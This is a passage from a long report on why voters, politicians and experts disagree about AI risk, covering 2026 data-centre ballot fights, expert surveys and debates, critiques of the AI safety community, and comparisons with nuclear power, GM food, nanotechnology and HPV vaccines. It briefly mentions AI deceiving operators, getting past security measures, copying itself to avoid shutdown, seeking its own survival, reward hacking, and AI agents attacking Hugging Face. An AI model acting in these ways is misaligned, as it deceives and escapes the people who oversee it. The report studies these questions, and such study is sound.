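The dispute over data centres is also about AI itself. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to having one nearby. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs a group called the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres represent both the rising price of energy and people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Residents who want to slow AI down have no local vote on training runs, but a data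 centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on.

A pollster could separate these motives by asking half of a sample about a data centre and the other half about an aluminium smelter with the same power use, water use and noise. Any extra opposition to the data centre would come from what people think of AI and the companies behind it. Until somebody does this, the 40 victories are strong evidence that people oppose data centres, weak evidence that they worry about AI, and almost no evidence that they worry about extinction.

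### Who followed whom

Politicians mostly followed voters on data centres. Democratic strategists began to push for a more populist line on technology after polls showed surprising concern about AI in conservative rural districts, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026). No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 cycle. Opposition to data centres had already jumped between the spring and the summer, before hundreds of advertisements attacking them appeared in the last months of the campaign. The advertisements may have strengthened that opposition, but most came too late to have started it.

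Republicans turned against data centres later and with more difficulty. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, also changed his position, and both men lost. The party's Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, its candidate in Ohio, who also lost.

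Trump did not follow, and said that communities that rejected data centres would end up "backwards and poor". But most Republicans, who could judge the noise and the bills for themselves, did not adopt his view.

Voters cannot check the chance of human extinction for themselves, so they have more reason to rely on people they trust than they do when judging costs they can see. Republicans' general concern about AI fell as Trump embraced the technology, which fits this explanation. The record therefore suggests that politicians follow voters on visible costs but have more influence over how voters see distant or technical dangers. This conclusion rests on a handful of events over less than two years, however, and voters and politicians were watching each other throughout.

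### What changed after 2024

The 2026 campaign seems to contradict Battiston and colleagues. Their experiment in late 2024 found that hearing a politician talk about AI did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and in some cases made them less willing. They offered this as a reason for politicians' silence on AI, since parties look for subjects that divide voters and these messages had brought optimists and pessimists closer together. They also suggested that parties thought it too early to take a position while nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI.

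By 2026 it was easier to say who was losing from AI. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether parties can exploit AI depends on whom the public believes it helps and harms. With a data centre, people can identify a technology company that benefits and neighbours who are harmed. The invented politician in the experiment had talked only about jobs and the economy in general. Battiston and colleagues cite research in which moving jobs abroad won more support than automation and AI did for candidates who promised to protect workers, perhaps because a foreign factory, like a data centre, is easier to picture and to blame.

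Trump, the Republican leader, had also taken a side. In 2024, a Democrat who attacked the AI industry would not obviously have been attacking Republicans. After Trump issued his orders and many of the industry's donors gave to his party, the same attack fitted Democrats' existing argument about billionaires. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, this would be a change of subsystem in the opposite direction from Idaho's, because it moved AI into an area where the parties were already fighting.

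The experiment and the election may conflict less than they seem to. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles what Democrats said in 2026, was not among those that discouraged people from signing. Approving a limit on data centres also takes almost no effort from someone already in the voting booth. The results show how people voted, but not whether the issue brought them to the polls. If AI had mobilised voters, turnout should have risen more in towns with a measure on the ballot than in similar towns without one. Researchers could make this comparison from the published returns.

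## How experts and advocates divide

Voters may look to experts to judge the chance of human extinction, but the experts disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, and the two shared a Turing Award for helping to invent modern AI, so even people with very similar training can reach very different conclusions. Many other experts, however, seem to divide by community.

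### Where the communities came from

The AI safety community began largely among transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner. He then came to believe it would probably kill everyone, and his essays drew readers to LessWrong, the main forum of a movement that calls itself rationalist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case to academics, and from the 2010s effective altruists supplied recruits and money. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe how the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these philosophical worries into a research programme for engineers. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

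AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science, and its researchers mostly examined systems already in use. In 2018, for instance, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software misclassified the sex of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame failures on badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers blame institutions that reproduce old inequalities.

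Accelerationists inherited Silicon Valley's libertarian distrust of regulation. Around 2022, pseudonymous Twitter accounts began to promote "effective accelerationism", a name that plays on effective altruism. Andreessen named two of these accounts among his "patron saints" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also listed both existential risk and "tech ethics" as enemy ideas, although the two camps often oppose each other.

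The left-right divide does not explain that opposition. Effective altruists' own surveys have repeatedly found that most of them place themselves on the left or centre-left, and AI ethics critics also seem to lean left, judging by their writing. Nobody seems to have done a comparable survey of accelerationists' politics.

Safety and ethics specialists seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among specialists with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, compared with about half if pairing were random. But this figure evidently leaves out the 51% of regular authors whose papers used terms from both fields and who don't clearly belong to either side.

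Experts also divide by professional background. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on research with human subjects.

Part of the division is over how to define AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project aiming to reduce harm from AI. Research on biased hiring software would qualify, but safety researchers and organisations often do not talk about their field that way.

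### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the exact points at which experts' arguments diverge. They used episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The host, an AI researcher, interviews scientists, executives and writers, often for two or three hours.

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, then broke the summary down into conclusions and the premises that supported them. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work and wrote the final version. The models also supplied premises that a guest had left unsaid but that the argument needed. They sorted every premise into one of five types:

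- A factual premise states what is or has been the case.
- A forecast states what will happen.
- A causal premise states what leads to what.
- An evaluative premise states what is good or bad.
- A definitional premise states what a term means.

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, illustrate this comparison. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable. He expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, which would let engineers add guardrails at each stage. If some AIs went rogue, he argued, people could use good ones against them. He also said that past technologies had prompted countermeasures and that jet engines became safer as engineers improved them.

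Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. He compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run for a century or more without a bug. The software would also be rewriting itself, and humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

The models identified seven disagreements between the two men and classed three as "roots", meaning they did not depend on any other. One was a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another was a causal question about whether good AIs could make a catastrophe recoverable. The third was a factual question about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance. In the models' analysis, the other four would disappear if the two men agreed on the forecast.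 Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two men do not differ in values, since both regard extinction as unacceptable.

LeCun and Yampolskiy seem to disagree about more than how fast AI will improve. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can fully verify complex software, and he would still doubt it if they agreed on the forecast. Their conclusions are also less contradictory than they look. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, yet most people consider the risk of flying manageable. The two may disagree partly about how much safety to demand before building something, which is a question of values.

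Across the whole podcast, the models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. These gave 9,182 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion from different people, and the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The table compares the types of premise the guests used in these pairs with the types underlying their disagreements.

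| Type of premise | Share of premises (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Causal | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Evaluative | 16.6 | 11.1 |
| Definitional | 5.5 | 4.0 |

Forecasts and causes account for two-thirds of the root disagreements but only about two-fifths of the premises, so they are more contentious than other types of premise. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for people. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, though the recordings go back to 2018, when AI was far less capable.

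The pattern differed for AI companions, where values made up 30% of root disagreements. Guests disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be good, a question no forecast would settle. However, this comparison rests on far fewer conclusions.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check the later step, in which the models marked which premises conflicted, and the main finding depends on that step. One interviewer also chose the guests. On a technical podcast, they may prefer to give technical reasons and not mention money, loyalty or temperament.

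Some arguments about AI risk are more about what evidence a claim needs than about what will happen. Andreessen told Fridman that claims about existential risk lack testable hypotheses and amount to religious speculation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies, makes nearly the same objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She and Andreessen would agree on little else about AI policy, so a person's camp does not determine which arguments they find persuasive. The objection applies less well to some claims. For example, Yudkowsky told Fridman that the critical moment comes when an AI can deceive its operators or get past security measures, and researchers can test for both abilities.

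Koçak and colleagues say that theories based on culture and moral values would not have predicted their results. But the results seem consistent with Kahan's theory that worldview affects which claims about the world people accept. He would expect opponents to argue about causes and forecasts even if different values caused their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show why a guest believes a premise.

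### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, discussion might bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes an attempt in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. The worried participants were all specialists in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives each group's median answer.

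| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the debate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
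| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly converged, and many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median worried participant, so neither misunderstanding nor lack of effort explains the continued disagreement.

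The participants also did not expect events before 2030 to settle much. They searched for questions whose answers would change their minds, and one of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

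The institute attributes much of the remaining disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. It also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that this trust may follow from the group's position, since sceptics can appeal to the historical record while anyone predicting a break with it has to explain why.

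Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, but relying on the judgement of people one respects is also often sensible.

The design cannot separate the effects of community, profession and opinion. The institute found its worried participants through the wider effective altruist community and the staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap does not measure how much experts in general disagree. People with less extreme views might also have been easier to persuade.

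The sceptics assume slow change, but forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to progress on AI tests that then happened, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The specialists underestimated progress too. The sceptics could still be right about extinction, but they had said that real demonstrations of danger would move them more than theory, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

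### What surveys of researchers find

Most AI researchers are at neither extreme. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, 1,489 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part.

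Researchers can also expect both great benefits and great danger. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development.

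Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about their reasons. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
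| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups differed most over how serious the danger is. They mostly agreed that researchers should be concerned about it, and industry respondents were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Field identifies two clusters of belief, with some experts regarding AI as a controllable tool and others expecting it to become an agent that people may not be able to control.

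Field suggests that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity explained about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The term comes from the safety community's own literature, so knowing it may partly be a sign of belonging to that community. Sceptics could also point out that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

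Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three of which were warnings about technology. None had a clear effect, but with 87 people split among four texts, the survey could have detected only a large effect. Judging by the averages, only seven safety researchers rated the statements, and most of the survey's safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded it.

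Education does not reliably make people more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two polls that quoted the 2023 statement on extinction word for word. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The polls were a year apart, but timing alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

### Critics of the safety community

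Sociologists and other critics have asked how the AI safety community sustains its beliefs. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates about how to do the most good and takes a job at an AI company. The student then notices that the same community increasingly influences how industry, universities and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues examine the practices that hold the community together, including career advice, online forums, forecasting and prize competitions. Money also helped, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried funded many such projects before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

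Much of this also describes ordinary academic fields, which recruit students, award prizes and publish their own journals. But the safety community has built unusually many of its institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this helped it avoid academia's problems but perhaps lost it some of academia's strengths. A safety researcher's forum post may never reach a reviewer who is unsympathetic to its assumptions.

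Shared institutions cannot explain all of the worry. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, made their careers in academic machine learning and began to warn about extinction late in life. In IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton calls a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. The safety community may have influenced both men through its writings, but it did not train or employ them.

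Ahmed is more critical in the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, which presents AI safety as a field that depends on urgency it creates and owes much to American hostility towards China. This description fits Amodei's worries about China better than Krueger's call for an international moratorium, and it does not fit the Chinese scientists who signed the 2023 statement.

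Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres look further back in the community's history. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists give great weight to the interests of future generations, and the older movements on the list mostly look forward to technology transforming humanity. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their argument that these ideas motivate much of the race to build human-level AI and have roots in Anglo-American eugenics.

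In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, and many people who are speeding it up, so it can't explain why they disagree. It is more useful for explaining why both groups take superintelligence so seriously, which is the question Gebru and Torres ask, though the prospect of profit might explain much of the companies' interest. Whether a belief's disreputable origins count against it is a separate question.

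### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

The quarrel between safety and ethics researchers became public in 2023, with the statement on extinction and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that critics accused signatories of trying to shut out competitors or of ignoring urgent harms. Gebru has told TIME that imagining a sentient machine helps hide the poorly paid people whose work AI depends on. Engineers complain that AI ethics demands for "justice" can be hard to turn into changes to a model.

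The claim that warnings about extinction distract from present harms can be partly tested. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, described earlier, found that readers of dramatic warnings stayed concerned about current problems. Roytburg and Miller state the claim without testing it, but they counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety had not displaced ethics at the conferences they studied. Ethics researchers might still have published more if safety had attracted less money and talent.

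The number of ethics papers may matter less than what researchers can publish in them. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications can contain. A large number of ethics papers does not refute them, because a researcher can measure bias in a model without criticising the company that built it.

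### Who gets hired and funded

Beliefs about extinction seem to vary between companies that do almost the same work. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well but were "locked in a race". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both men were giving personal views rather than survey results, and Hubinger's job is to prevent such an outcome.

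Such a belief could become common at a company without anyone changing their mind. People who think extinction is impossible are unlikely to apply for a job preventing it, and those who think it nearly certain may refuse to work for any company that builds advanced AI. The safety staff would therefore tend to be worried but hopeful that their work helps. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed both for a series that Smartmania describes. Palisade found its subjects through personal contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented.

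Pay might push beliefs in the opposite direction. Koçak and colleagues compared conclusions about AI on the Fridman podcast, controlling for topic. Industry leaders' odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about 43% lower than academics', and those of technical staff in industry were about 55% lower. These figures cover every kind of risk in the study, including job losses. Optimists may choose to work in industry, or working there may make people optimistic. Executives may also be more careful about what they say in public.

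Grants create a similar problem on the other side. A researcher whose salary comes from a fund for preventing extinction has a financial reason not to conclude that extinction is very unlikely. Researchers could separate selection from influence by surveying applicants to a safety fellowship before admissions decisions and then, a few years later, comparing the views of those who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. The same method would work for jobs at AI companies.

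A company's money could bias its staff in either direction. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's subjects, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Her salary gives her a reason to play down the danger, but some critics think warnings of extinction help companies by making their products sound powerful.

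## Earlier disputes over technology

American political parties disagree strongly about climate change, moderately about nuclear power and very little about genetically modified food. Like the dispute over AI, all three disputes began with warnings that most people could not check for themselves. Comparing them may show why parties take sides over a technology. Useful points of comparison are who raised the alarm, when the parties took sides, what the technology came to stand for, and whether evidence later narrowed the gap.

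### Nuclear power

Some of the first prominent critics of nuclear power worked on it. Around 1970 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a US government laboratory, argued that official limits on radiation exposure were far too lax. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division to campaign against reactors. Democrats and Republicans had both supported nuclear power in the 1950s. During the 1970s environmentalists came to see it as a reckless industry protected by a secretive government, and support fell more among Democrats than among Republicans. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania strengthened opposition.

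The partisan gap has lasted, though its size depends on the question asked. The table draws on Electricity Forum's *Support for nuclear power hits new high*, Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) and a 2025 Gallup poll.

| Poll | Answer | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap |
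|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2010 (Electricity Forum) | Favours nuclear energy | 74 | 51 | 23 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Favours nuclear energy | 74 | 46 | 28 |
| Pew Research Center, 2020 | Favours more nuclear plants | 53 | 37 | 16 |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Favours more nuclear plants | 69 | 52 | 17 |
| Gallup, 2026 | Wants more emphasis on nuclear energy | 52 | 42 | 10 |

Between 2020 and 2025, support for more nuclear plants rose by about 15 points in each party, so the gap between the parties stayed about the same. In the 2026 poll, the parties were closer on nuclear power than on any of the other five energy sources, including wind, where they were 59 points apart.

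Democratic leaders changed their position well before many of their voters did. President Obama announced $8.3 billion in loan guarantees for new reactors in 2010, partly to win Republican votes for a climate bill. In 2023 the Biden administration committed over $1 billion to keeping existing plants open, but Gallup found that voters were still sharply divided by party. A better explanation for the softening may be that people came to see nuclear power as a source of clean electricity as well as a safety risk. Pew found that 40% of people who favour more plants gave clean or low-carbon electricity as their main reason, while 44% of opponents gave safety. A Democrat who worries about the climate can come to support reactors without changing their mind about accidents.

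### Genetically modified food

Scientists who had developed genetic engineering were the first to raise the alarm about it. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and the suspension held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. Environmental and consumer groups, mostly in Europe, led the later fight over genetically modified food. American modified soya began to arrive there in 1996, a few months after British ministers admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. That admission had led many Europeans to distrust officials who told them food was safe.

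European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops for several years. In the European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, and no member state had a majority in favour. Meanwhile, American farmers planted modified maize and soya almost everywhere. Many Americans also had doubts, but these differed little by party. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats thought modified food was worse for people's health than other food.

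Evidence did little to reassure the American public. Another Pew survey, published in 2015, found that 88% of scientists in a large professional association thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of adults. This 51-point gap between scientists and the public is as wide as many partisan gaps.

In a 2012 essay for The Scientist, the risk researcher Susanna Priest attributed consumers' unease about genetically modified food to unwelcome consequences, a lack of benefit to the shopper, no say in the decision and a sense that the food was unnatural. These reasons apply about equally in America and Europe, so they explain the unease better than they explain why Europe restricted the crops and America did not. National differences in trust and regulation probably matter more. American regulators mostly judge a modified crop as they would any other product, while EU law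 requires extra scrutiny of crops that are genetically modified. Jasanoff and Kim's idea of national imaginaries fits this contrast fairly well.

Genetically modified food does not fit the theory of cultural cognition well. Egalitarians could have objected to the power of a corporation, Monsanto, and to a possible threat to nature, yet Democrats did not turn against the food more than Republicans did. One likely reason is that no party leader made it an issue. Politicians from farming states in both parties supported the crops, and members of both parties voted for the labelling law that Obama signed in 2016.

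### The nanotechnology experiment

Nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, once looked likely to cause a similar fight. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that it was one of several technologies that could drive humanity extinct. In *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*, Pincock reported that the British think tank Demos had warned that companies could expect the kind of trouble crop firms had faced unless public debate started earlier.

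*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment, published in a journal the following year, on how opinion of nanotechnology would develop as people learned more about it. Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, so some researchers expected support to grow with knowledge. Kahan's team instead expected people to divide by worldview as they learned more.

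The team surveyed 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. It drew them at random from a polling company's panel of about 40,000 and weighted the answers to match the national population. About 1,500 people read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. About 350 others also read a paragraph on its benefits and a paragraph on its risks, in random order. The benefits included food containers that kill bacteria, faster computers, new treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The risk paragraph said that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some nanomaterials might damage the environment or harm people who breathed them in, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

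Everyone then said whether the risks would slightly or greatly outweigh the benefits, or the reverse. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). They measured worldview with 12 statements about hierarchy and 18 about individualism, and sorted people into four groups by whether they scored above or below average on each scale. The table gives average scores.

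| Group | Definition only | Balanced information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

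The information had no effect on the overall average because it moved people in opposite directions. Among those who read only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were more favourable than hierarchical individualists by 0.08 points, which could be due to chance. Among those who read the balanced information, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points. Both groups of communitarians were more worried after reading it, so individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy. Liberals and conservatives also diverged, as did Black and white respondents, but the difference between Republicans and Democrats was not statistically significant, so a poll that recorded only party could have missed the effect.

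Braman and colleagues also found a flaw in the argument that people support nanotechnology more as they learn about it. Among participants given only a definition of nanotechnology, 81% of those already familiar with it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private guns and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology would not explain. Individualists were more likely both to take an interest in nanotechnology and to dismiss many kinds of risk.

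The gap of 0.24 was small, at 8% of the scale's range. The 350 informed people fell into four groups of perhaps 90 each, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance when a difference is in the predicted direction. They also asked their questions immediately, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted.

### Why nanotechnology stayed out of politics

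Nanotechnology never became a lasting source of polarization. In a 2006 poll for the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows*, views on who should oversee nanotechnology did not differ by party. Priest and Greenhalgh (2011), in *Nanotechnology as an experiment in democracy*, followed 76 South Carolinians from 2007 to 2009 and found their opinions remarkably stable. About two-thirds had a positive impression at the start, and over 80% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. The participants were not a random sample, and some dropped out, but national surveys also show no sign of a public dispute.

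Nanotechnology did not cause widespread public alarm, despite some frightening events. In 2006 Germans reported serious breathing problems after using a household cleaner called "Magic Nano", and in 2009 researchers described lung disease and deaths among Chinese factory workers exposed to nanoparticles. The link to nanotechnology was unclear in both cases (the cleaner may not have contained any nanoparticles), but uncertainty had not prevented alarm about other technologies.

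Priest thinks that nanotechnology offends people's ideas about nature less than altering DNA does, because it rearranges ordinary materials. Bosso (2024) notes that the government funded research into nanotechnology's health and environmental risks while the technology was being developed, which had not happened with post-war pesticides. That research may have reassured campaigners and regulators, but probably not the many people who had never heard of it. A simpler explanation is that most Americans never gave nanotechnology much thought and hardly anyone knew it was disputed, so an opinion about it could not show which side someone was on. A 2012 Harris poll, reported by IEEE Spectrum, found that public awareness was falling. *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (Rose, 2015) found that the technology was still largely unfamiliar despite its growing use in consumer products.

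The experiment is therefore compatible with the later calm. Braman and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become controversial, as nuclear power had, but they said their results did not mean this was inevitable. They showed how people might divide if they were told about the risks and asked for a verdict, and few people outside the laboratory had that experience. The calm does not prove that the technology was safe, either. Priest and Greenhalgh worried that regulation would develop too slowly without public pressure.

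### Two vaccines against cancer

Hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and cause cancer, and American health officials recommended routine childhood vaccination against each. Most states made the hepatitis B vaccine compulsory for schoolchildren with little argument, but the HPV vaccine caused a national dispute. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) attributes the different reactions mainly to how the vaccines reached the public.

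The hepatitis B vaccine became a school requirement by the usual route. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for all children, and state health boards then added it to the list of vaccinations that schools require. Legislatures had given the boards this power, so politicians had no vote to fight over and campaigners had little reason to get involved. Parents mostly heard about the vaccine from a doctor they had chosen.

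Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, sought accelerated approval and obtained it in 2006. The approval at first covered only women and girls because the faster process was justified by the danger of cervical cancer. The CDC then recommended the vaccine for girls of 11 and 12, before most would be sexually active, and newspapers asked whether it would encourage promiscuity. Merck also paid for a campaign to make state legislatures require the vaccine. It worked through Women in Government, a group religious conservatives were bound to notice because it was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Governor Rick Perry of Texas, who had received campaign money from Merck, required vaccination by executive order, but the state legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

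Dozens of states considered making the HPV vaccine compulsory in the following years, and all but one refused. Groups on the religious right had promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval if vaccination stayed voluntary. By 2014 only about 40% of American girls aged 13 to 17 had received all three doses. While legislators were fighting over HPV, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds were vaccinated against hepatitis B.

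An experiment by Kahan's team supports part of this account. As with nanotechnology, balanced information about the HPV vaccine pushed people with opposite worldviews further apart. The researchers then attributed the arguments to fictional health experts. People divided most when an expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already leaned towards and an expert with opposite values argued against it. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared. This suggests that most people were willing to follow a health expert as long as the experts did not seem to be arguing for their own cultural group's side.

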